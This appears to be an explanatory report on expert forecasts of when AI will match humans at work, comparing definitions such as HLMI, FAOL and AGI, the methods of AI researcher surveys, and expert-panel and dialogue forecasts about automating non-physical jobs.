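# When human-level machine intelligence is expected, and whether it would fully automate non-physical jobs

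## What do "human-level machine intelligence" and "non-physical job" mean?

Human-level machine intelligence is a hypothetical stage of artificial intelligence (AI) at which machines can do people's work in every or nearly every field. For more than fifty years, researchers have been estimating when it might arrive. The earliest poll that Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* is from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how long it would take to develop computers with the intelligence of an adult.

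The timing of human-level machine intelligence matters for employment because employers have a reason to replace workers with machines that do everything the workers do for less money. People who work at a computer look the most exposed, because replacing them doesn't require a robot. But forecasters have used similar names for different events. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two descriptions of what sounds like the same achievement were about seventy years apart.

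### Five definitions

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, use the least demanding definition. In the questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They defined it by behaviour because it is unclear what intelligence is or how to measure it, and they avoided the phrase "human-level" because it put some respondents off. The definition is rather vague. A typical human can't perform surgery, for example, so respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon. Müller and Bostrom themselves later questioned "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. The wording doesn't exclude manual trades or mention cost. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, has a more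 precise definition: machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, use the same name for a stricter standard. In their 2023 survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. This includes manual work; the survey's sample tasks include folding laundry and wiring a new house. They told respondents to disregard tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility (whether a machine could do the work) rather than adoption (whether anybody actually uses one in place of a person). By this definition, HLMI could arrive without anyone immediately losing a job.

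Other respondents in the same survey were asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which it would be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. FAOL is defined in terms of occupations rather than tasks. *What Makes Work from Home Work?* (Nestoriak and Oh, 2025) describes a task as a distinct activity with a specific outcome, and an occupation as a common set of work that a group of jobs shares. For example, reconciling an account is a task within the occupation of accountancy.

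The survey's median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though it is hard to see which occupation would be left once machines can do every task. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. They suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may answer about adoption despite the instruction not to. The second explanation is plausible because specialists make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. It also wrongly attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet, to the 2023 survey's HLMI question.

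More recent definitions tend to leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). For this panel, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This limit is loose, since few employers would replace workers to save money if the system cost five times their wage. The panel forecasts the year in which more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists.

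"AGI" has no fixed meaning outside the panel. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", without specifying whether that includes manual work, while Google DeepMind's 2023 scale of AGI levels concerns non-physical tasks.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, sets the highest standard of performance. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines it as an AI that matches or beats top human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe it as the capacity to automate almost all remote cognitive work, given adequate resources, so a very expensive TED-AI would still count. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, will arrive. This is AI good enough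 that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Definition | Standard | Physical work | Cost | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | A typical human, in most professions | Included | No condition | Feasibility |
| HLMI | Better than human workers at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Feasibility, explicitly |
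| FAOL | Better than human workers in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Feasibility, explicitly |
| AGI (panel definition) | 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of non-physical tasks | Excluded | At most five times the human cost | A product on sale, whether or not employers use it |
| TED-AI | Top experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks | Excluded | No condition | Feasibility |

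Towards the bottom of the table, the standard of performance rises but the range of work shrinks, so the definitions do not run in order from least to most demanding. For example, HLMI would require a machine that can wire a house, but TED-AI would not.

### One accountant, five answers

A hypothetical accountant spends most of the week on clients' books, but also visits their premises to count stock and signs audit reports. In this example, an AI on the market does all the desk work better than nine in ten accountants and for less than an accountant's pay, but no robot can manage the stock count and the law requires a human signature.

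In this job, the AI already meets the panel's definition of AGI. Accountancy is mainly non-physical, so the stock count is excluded, and the signature can fall within the tenth of tasks that the definition does not require. The AI does not meet the TED-AI standard until it is as good as the best accountants. It fails HLMI and FAOL because of the stock count. The signature is harder to judge under those two definitions, but if its whole value is that a person answers for the audit, the instruction about juries probably excludes it. The AI does not yet carry out the whole profession, as Müller and Bostrom's definition requires, but that definition covers only "most professions", so AI could meet it without being able to replace accountants.

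Under all five definitions, the firm might still be employing the accountant.

### How many jobs are non-physical?

A non-physical job is one whose output a person can produce at a computer or by talking, without manual labour. White-collar work is a looser category because it includes some physical work. For example, a mail clerk works in an office but handles parcels all day, and an architect walks around building sites. Remote work is narrower in one respect, since it excludes jobs that consist entirely of talking to people face to face.

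The usual estimate of the share of jobs that are non-physical is an estimate of how many can be done from home. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) started with nearly 1,000 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that draws on surveys of workers. They excluded any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions, such as most of its workers being outdoors every day, or handling and moving objects being very important to the job. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages. Dingel and Neiman call the figure an upper bound because they excluded only jobs with features that clearly rule out working from home. It includes nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers, and excluding them would lower the share of jobs by about six percentage points.

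The 37% figure is an imperfect count of non-physical jobs because it includes some physical jobs and leaves out some non-physical ones. The rules included childcare workers and couriers, though Dingel and Neiman rated both at zero when they judged the occupations by hand. The rules excluded telephone operators and travel agents. They also excluded 8.6% of employment solely because working directly with the public was very important in those jobs, and some of those people surely do little but talk.

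Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later used the language model GPT-4o to label each task in O*NET by whether a person could do it remotely. The model labeled 34% of tasks as remote. But only 13% of occupations had their five most important tasks all labeled as remote, and only 18% had their top three. The 13% is a share of occupations, so it can't be compared directly with the 37%, which is a share of jobs. Epoch AI also points out that the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job from home.

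The gap between 34% of tasks and 13% of occupations still shows that much non-physical work sits inside jobs that also have a physical or in-person part. This is true even of office jobs. By Dingel and Neiman's rules, only 65% of office and administrative support jobs, and 61% of those in architecture and engineering, can be done entirely from home. Nestoriak and Oh, of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, used a survey of employers from 2018 to 2022 and found that even occupations with high levels of telework offer it in only about two thirds of jobs. Telework was less common in jobs with tasks that depend on co-workers. "About a third of work" is therefore a fair summary of the non-physical category, as long as it isn't read as a third of workers having entirely non-physical jobs.

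### Why non-physical work could go first

Epoch AI expects that a large share of knowledge work could be automated before physical jobs can, simply because robotics has lagged behind. A company can run another copy of a program as soon as it has the computers, but every robot must be built, charged and repaired.

Robotics in late 2026 supports this, though perhaps not for long. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground's measure of relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. If the same pace continued for another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten. Non-physical work would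 then be automated only shortly before physical work, and definitions with and without physical work would give dates much closer together. However, Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, counts the relatively high cost of Agility Robotics' latest humanoids as a hurdle to widespread use.

### How to read a date

Forecasters estimate the probability that these events will happen by a given year. The median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so it could still come much later. The 10% date is the year by which the forecaster gives it a one in ten chance. In the 2023 survey, the 10% date for HLMI was 2027 and the median date was 2047, so two headlines could have dates 20 years apart based on the same answers.

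The forecasts also depend on how the answers were collected and combined. According to AI Impacts' own account of its survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents named years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Müller and Bostrom instead reported the median year, 2040. The mean in their poll was 2081, because their form accepted answers up to the year 5000 but none before 2012.

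Some dates are also conditional. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the overall chance reaches 50% some years later. The HLMI question is conditional on science continuing without major disruption.

### Three senses of "automated entirely"

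People who say that AI will fully automate non-physical jobs may mean that machines can do every task, that machines could do every job, or that nobody works in those jobs any more.

HLMI and TED-AI both concern tasks, though the word "virtually" in TED-AI's definition allows a few exceptions. The panel's definition of AGI is weaker still, since the machine could be unable to do two of the twenty tasks in an occupation. FAOL concerns whole jobs. In principle, a machine that can do every task can do the whole job, but in practice somebody has to decide which task comes next and carry the results from one to another. The list of tasks is also never quite complete. Nestoriak and Oh found that jobs within one occupation differ in the tasks they contain, so a machine that can do every task on the standard list for accountants may still be unable to do part of a particular accountant's job.

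None of the five definitions describes a world in which nobody works in these jobs. Whether that happens depends on adoption, which in turn depends on prices, employers' habits, and whether the law or customers require a person to do the work. Working from home is a modest example of how far adoption can trail feasibility. Dingel and Neiman estimated that up to 37% of US jobs could be done from home, but in Nestoriak and Oh's data, employers permitted it for 11.4% of workers. Other surveys give higher figures, but the Current Population Survey's 17.9% for September 2022 is still less than half of Dingel and Neiman's estimate.

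Sarma and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why AI researchers and economists often seem to disagree. Researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when it will affect the economy. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on the labour market until 2045 could therefore both be right.

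## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

Since 2012, several thousand AI researchers have answered surveys about when they expect machines to match people. Their median dates for HLMI, or something close to it, range from 2040 to 2061. Their median dates for FAOL are in the twenty-second century, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers disagree widely, and seemingly trivial changes to a question can move the answer by decades.

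### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

The earliest of these dates, 2040, comes from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll. Their standard was easier to meet than HLMI, so the later dates in subsequent surveys don't show that researchers became more pessimistic.

The main series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Each time, the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and they kept the questions almost identical to make the answers comparable. For the first three rounds, Grace and colleagues give the following years by which the respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance.

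| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The expected date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put HLMI 37 years away, compared with 45 years in 2016, but six years of that difference were just the time between the surveys. Over little more than the next year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier in the same period, after moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022.

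Sampling error is unlikely to have caused the drop. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who named years and found it statistically significant for both questions. They had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two had views very similar to those of the rest.

Oddly, researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks came forward by one year, and 11 of them moved later. The 2016 survey had included 18 of the tasks, and 15 of those had later dates in the newer surveys. So the 13-year drop may reflect a general impression, after ChatGPT, that the field was moving fast, more than revised judgments about what AI can do.

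The table omits a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, because it defined human-level machine intelligence differently and reworded many other questions. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that these changes make much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 results.

The newest round of the series took place in 2024. AI Impacts was still preparing the results in October 2025, and has since released them under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the summary "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests another move towards earlier dates, though neither the headline nor the summary gives one. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its respondents answered more than three years before December 2026, and even the 2024 respondents had seen none of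 the progress of the last two years. Researchers' opinions have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but that is a view about policy rather than timing.

### Who answered

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of authors who had published at six leading venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them. In a pilot, the organisers offered payment to about a thousand people and no payment to another thousand. After comparing the response rates, they offered everybody $50. A total of 2,778 people answered at least one question, 15% of those with a working address.

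The 15% response rate would be a problem if people with unusual views about the future of AI were much more likely to take part, but some evidence suggests they weren't. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any questions reached the end, so very few can have quit because of what was asked. AI Impacts did find that some groups responded less than others. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts also compares its survey with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

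A more serious weakness is that the respondents are experts in building AI, not in forecasting. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues point out that specialists in other subjects forecast poorly, and that answers to many of the survey's questions vary so widely that most respondents must be wrong. They defend the survey by arguing that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes fairly accurate. But averaging works less well if the errors are not independent, for example if thousands of people who read the same papers and news all lean in one direction.

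### From three answers to one date

No respondent wrote "2047" on behalf of the group. The organisers calculated it in three steps.

Each person first gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years. These figures are the median answers of the people who named years, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

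The organisers then fitted a continuous curve to each person's three points to get a probability for any year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set the curve's shape and how far it stretches over time. A computer picks the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the person's three probabilities and the curve's probabilities for the same years. The fit is good in the example above, because a gamma curve that passes through 50% at 20 years can reach 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53.

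A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three points, and it sometimes badly misrepresents what a person wrote. Adamczewski cites a respondent who put the chance at 90% after 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. When he refitted all the answers with more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, the group's result hardly changed, so this flaw has little practical effect.

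The last step has a much larger effect. The organisers averaged everyone's curves, year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

Here F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent's curve gives for year t, and N is the number of respondents (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL). The group's median date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose that two of five respondents are certain that machines will be able to do everything by 2040, and the other three see only a 10% chance by 2100. The average for 2100 is (100 + 100 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 5, or 46%, so the group's median date falls after 2100. If one of the three sceptics joins the optimists, the average for 2040 rises to at least 60%, and the median date moves more than sixty years, to 2040 or earlier.

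Something similar seems to happen with FAOL. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fell into two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The median date of 2116 comes not long after those years, roughly where the two clusters balance, and few researchers would give it as their own estimate. Opinion on HLMI was less polarised.

Averaging also stretches the forecast at both ends. A minority of confident optimists can lift the average to 10% early, and a minority of firm sceptics can keep it below 80% for centuries. The averaged curve for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037, 14 years after the survey, but the median answer among people asked about the chance of FAOL within 20 years was 2%. By Adamczewski's calculation, the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

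An alternative is to take the median respondent's probability in each year instead of the mean. Adamczewski prefers this, though with very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations because he thinks the two questions are about the same thing. This produces a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Another reason he gives for pooling is that a single figure would stop people from choosing the date they like. Among 20 articles that cite the survey, he found seven that gave a date from either question, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. However, 2073 is a useful summary only if the two groups of respondents had the same event in mind, since otherwise it is not the date for either event.

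A single date hides most of the disagreement, whichever method is used. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely respondents agreed. It narrowed in 2023 because more people took part.

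### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, the half of respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The organisers had divided respondents at random, so the two halves should have agreed.

The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and in questions about particular jobs. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. When the organisers asked people about 2043, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. Other respondents had to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, and 2043 would have been later than about 85% of their answers.

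The numbers in the question may influence the answers. To name a year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of existing, respondents must imagine it becoming nearly certain at some point. When asked for the chance within 10 years, they can answer zero, which was the median answer for FAOL.

The 2047 date combines the results from the two versions of the question, so it depends partly on the organisers' decision to give them about equal weight. Asking everyone to name years would have produced a date of about 2040, and asking everyone for probabilities would have produced about 2057. The weighting doesn't explain the shift since 2022, because even the later of the two 2023 results (34 years away) is sooner than the combined 2022 result (37 years away). Comparisons between surveys with the same wording are therefore more trustworthy than any single date.

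### Why "all occupations" comes 69 years after "all tasks"

The two halves of the HLMI group gave dates that differ far less than the HLMI and FAOL dates do. The HLMI and FAOL dates have been more than sixty years apart in each of the three surveys, so the gap is not an accident of one sample. Differences between the respondents can't explain it either, because the organisers randomly assigned who would answer which question. The cause is still unknown, but the published data help to test possible explanations.

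Averaging did not by itself create the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because most of the gap was already in the raw answers, before any curves were fitted or averaged. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Averaging may have widened the gap somewhat, since it can produce strange dates when opinion is polarised.

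Only the HLMI question included the assumption that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". People who answered about FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse or anything else that might halt research. This would push their dates later, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between the two forecasts. Among people who gave probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI within 40 years was 55%, while the mean chance of FAOL within 50 years was 25%. Respondents would have to think a catastrophe more likely than not to stop AI research from succeeding in the next 50 years for disruption alone to reduce 55% to 25%. The figures for 20 years ahead, 35% and 12%, would require a chance of disruption of about 65% in only two decades, which few AI researchers can believe.

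People may give later dates for occupations than for tasks because they picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey's dates for individual occupations give this explanation only limited support. Respondents expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job fairly soon, although it is physical, and an AI researcher's job much later, although it can be done at a computer.

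The word "labor" in the FAOL question may have led respondents to answer about adoption instead of feasibility. But the job of AI researcher fits this explanation poorly too. No licensing law protects the job, customers don't insist on a human, and the employers are the companies most eager to use AI. If respondents had slow adoption in mind, they should have expected less delay for this job than for almost any other.

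Before the FAOL question, which covers all occupations, the organisers asked respondents when each of four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then asked respondents to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and to give a date for that too. Someone who had just answered psychotherapists and 2120, for example, could hardly then give an earlier date for all occupations, since that would include psychotherapists.

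People in the HLMI group received no such prompt. In principle they should have looked for the hardest task in the world, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, but many of them seem not to have. VentureBeat reports that respondents to the same survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (AI took about three). They expected HLMI in only 24 years, slightly before AI could solve such a problem. This suggests that people who read "every task" think of typical tasks rather than the hardest ones, although the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since machines could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that no mathematician has solved.

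The order of the questions is the most convincing of these explanations, because it applies to everyone in the FAOL group and no one in the HLMI group, and because it would make the FAOL dates later, as observed. It is still a conjecture, but organisers could test it by asking half of the HLMI group to name the last task that machines will master, and only then to give a date for all tasks. If the explanation is right, that half should give much later dates than the rest of the group.

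The gap may also reflect a real difference of opinion. Grace and colleagues allow that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The need to connect tasks and handle work that a list of tasks leaves out could justify a delay of some years. A delay of 69 years is harder to defend, because deciding what to do next is itself a task, and HLMI covers every task.

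Grace and colleagues derived a third estimate without asking for a date. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This can't show that the HLMI date is correct, because it describes the median area of research, while machines that do everything would depend on progress in the slowest one. But it fits the idea that researchers in 2023 expected machines to handle most tasks by roughly 2047, and would have given a later date if prompted to think about the last few tasks.

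### What the dates imply for non-physical jobs

No question in the 2023 survey covered non-physical jobs as a group, but the HLMI and FAOL forecasts imply minimum probabilities for their automation. HLMI covers all tasks, including every non-physical one, so the respondents' 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 implies at least a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every non-physical task better and more cheaply than people by that year. By the same reasoning, the FAOL answers imply at least a 50% chance by 2116 that machines will be able to do every non-physical occupation. These two minimums concern nearly the same event, so the puzzling 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts applies equally to non-physical work.

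The answers about particular tasks are more informative. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Many of these are desk work, such as answering telephone banking queries, translating text, writing a good high-school history essay, and finding and patching a security flaw. Respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model without help. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in less than a year if it chose to, so a task could be feasible before employers could buy a product that does it.

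Grace and colleagues show the four most distant milestones on a separate chart, with a scale marked from 2050 to 2150 instead of 2025 to 2035. One of them, installing the wiring in a house, is physical. A person can do the other three at a desk: writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

The occupations are divided similarly, with truck driver and retail salesperson on the chart of near milestones and surgeon and AI researcher on the chart of distant ones. Each pair mixes different kinds of work. Driving a truck and performing surgery are both physical, but respondents expected machines to master them at very different times. They seem to have ranked jobs by how much training and judgment the work requires rather than by whether it is physical. That conflicts with the argument that non-physical work will be automated first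 because software is ahead of robotics.

The date they gave for automating AI researchers may be unreliable. They know this job better than any other on the list, including the parts that are hard to describe, and they may have underrated similar parts of driving a truck or selling shoes. They may also have found it unpleasant to predict the end of their own profession. According to AI Impacts, people skipped the question about the number of years until AI researchers would be automatable more often than any other ordinary question in the survey, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

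Compared with 2016, respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys expected AI researchers' work to be automated earlier. They expected later dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, whose jobs involve physical objects or customers. This pattern is consistent with non-physical work moving up in the expected order of automation, but AI research is only one occupation, and respondents still placed it among the last to be automated.

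AI researcher is also the only one of the four occupations that is plainly non-physical, and it is not a typical non-physical job. Far more people keep accounts, process insurance claims or answer customers' emails, and the survey gives no dates for those occupations. If the respondents did rank jobs by the judgment they require, many of these would become automatable well before AI research, and the date for the last non-physical job would be a poor guide to the dates for most of them.

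## When do forecasters expect AI to match people at non-physical work?

Forecasts for non-physical work alone vary nearly as much as the surveys' forecasts for all work. The answers of a large expert panel imply a median date in the late 2050s. In 2023, three specialists debating the automation of remote jobs gave dates of 2027, 2036 and 2063. Leaders of AI companies have mostly named dates before 2031, and OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI was already here. Most of the later dates were given before the AI progress of autumn 2026, and forecasters who changed their dates this year have mostly moved them earlier.

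### The expert panel's date is nearer 2057 than 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started in 2025 with about 340 experts, including policy researchers and people working in the AI industry. A sample of the American public also answers the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the panel's AGI forecasts in the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast but leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Multiplying each probability by 80% to include that chance gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

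| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Because 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall median is about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% overall chance by that year.

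These products are only approximate, because 80% and 50% are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose a panel of three experts answered two questions. They put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 90%, 50% and 20%. If the experts are in the same order on both questions, their overall chances by 2050 are about 86%, 40% and 10%, and the median is 40%, as in the table. But if the last two experts swap their answers to the second question, the overall chances are about 86%, 16% and 25%, and the median falls to 25%, though the median answer to each question is unchanged. Real forecasters are probably closer to the first case, since people who are sure that AGI will arrive tend to expect it soon. So 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate, but an exact figure would require each person's answers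 to both questions.

There is also some doubt about which event the panel was dating. The main text of the institute's post compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and sets no limit on cost. Beating top performers is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional, so any panellists who had the footnote in mind would have given later dates.

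The experts already expected more from AI than they had a year earlier. In the same round, they repeated a forecast from summer 2025 of how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth round, which ran until 10 June and covered catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarianism. That round gave no new date for AGI, so the 2050 figure predates the models released in the autumn.

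### A forecast of what the panel will say

The panel's AGI question is about what panellists will agree on, which could differ from what AI can do. A similar question in the panel's first round caused confusion. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and journalists repeated it. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* said that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline only a 23% chance.

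Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate who is predicted to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

A panellist might think there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to say it did. The average share she expects is therefore 10% of 80% plus 90% of 15%, or 21.5%. If she reports the most likely share instead, she writes 15%. If she misreads the question as asking for her own view, she writes 10%. The published 23% could be a mixture of all three kinds of answer.

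Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied to Bouchard in a personal capacity. He accepted that the results should have mentioned that panellists were choosing the "best matching" scenario, but defended asking about the panel's vote. He argued that reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and that a vote lets the institute score forecasts and reward accuracy. A forum writer called titotal then explained the error in more detail. Bouchard says this helped persuade the institute, which corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

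Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario was nearly AGI and might push people's answers upwards. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The objection has become less convincing, because Murphy mentioned that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, and late-2026 models do far more in software than it describes.

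The AGI question in the eighth round avoids the main error, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. A panellist who thinks this has a 40% chance answers 40%. The vote would also hardly matter for an obvious event, such as Bouchard's example of a volcanic eruption, which practically every volcanologist would acknowledge. But AGI under the panel's definition would be much harder to observe, since nobody plans to compare an AI with a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. Panellists would have to infer the result from scattered evidence, and cautious ones might wait for years before agreeing. The panel's dates are therefore more likely to be too late than too early for the capability itself. Murphy's defence is also weaker here than for a 2030 question, because few people forecast more carefully today for a reward in 2050.

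### Three dates for replacing remote workers

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, Habryka asked three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years (2027). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said 13 years (2036). Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said 40 years (2063), with a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75.

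All three were forecasting when automation would be feasible. Kokotajlo expected that AI would take longer to actually replace workers. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of productive people would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because employers wouldn't use them immediately.

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model. They estimated how much computation a company would need to train an AI that can do the work, counted better algorithms as reductions in that amount, and estimated when a company could afford it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He thought developers could train a system almost entirely on very short tasks, such as predicting what comes next in a text, with a little training on long ones. His rough figures were 100 trillion short examples and at most 100 million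 tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days) each.

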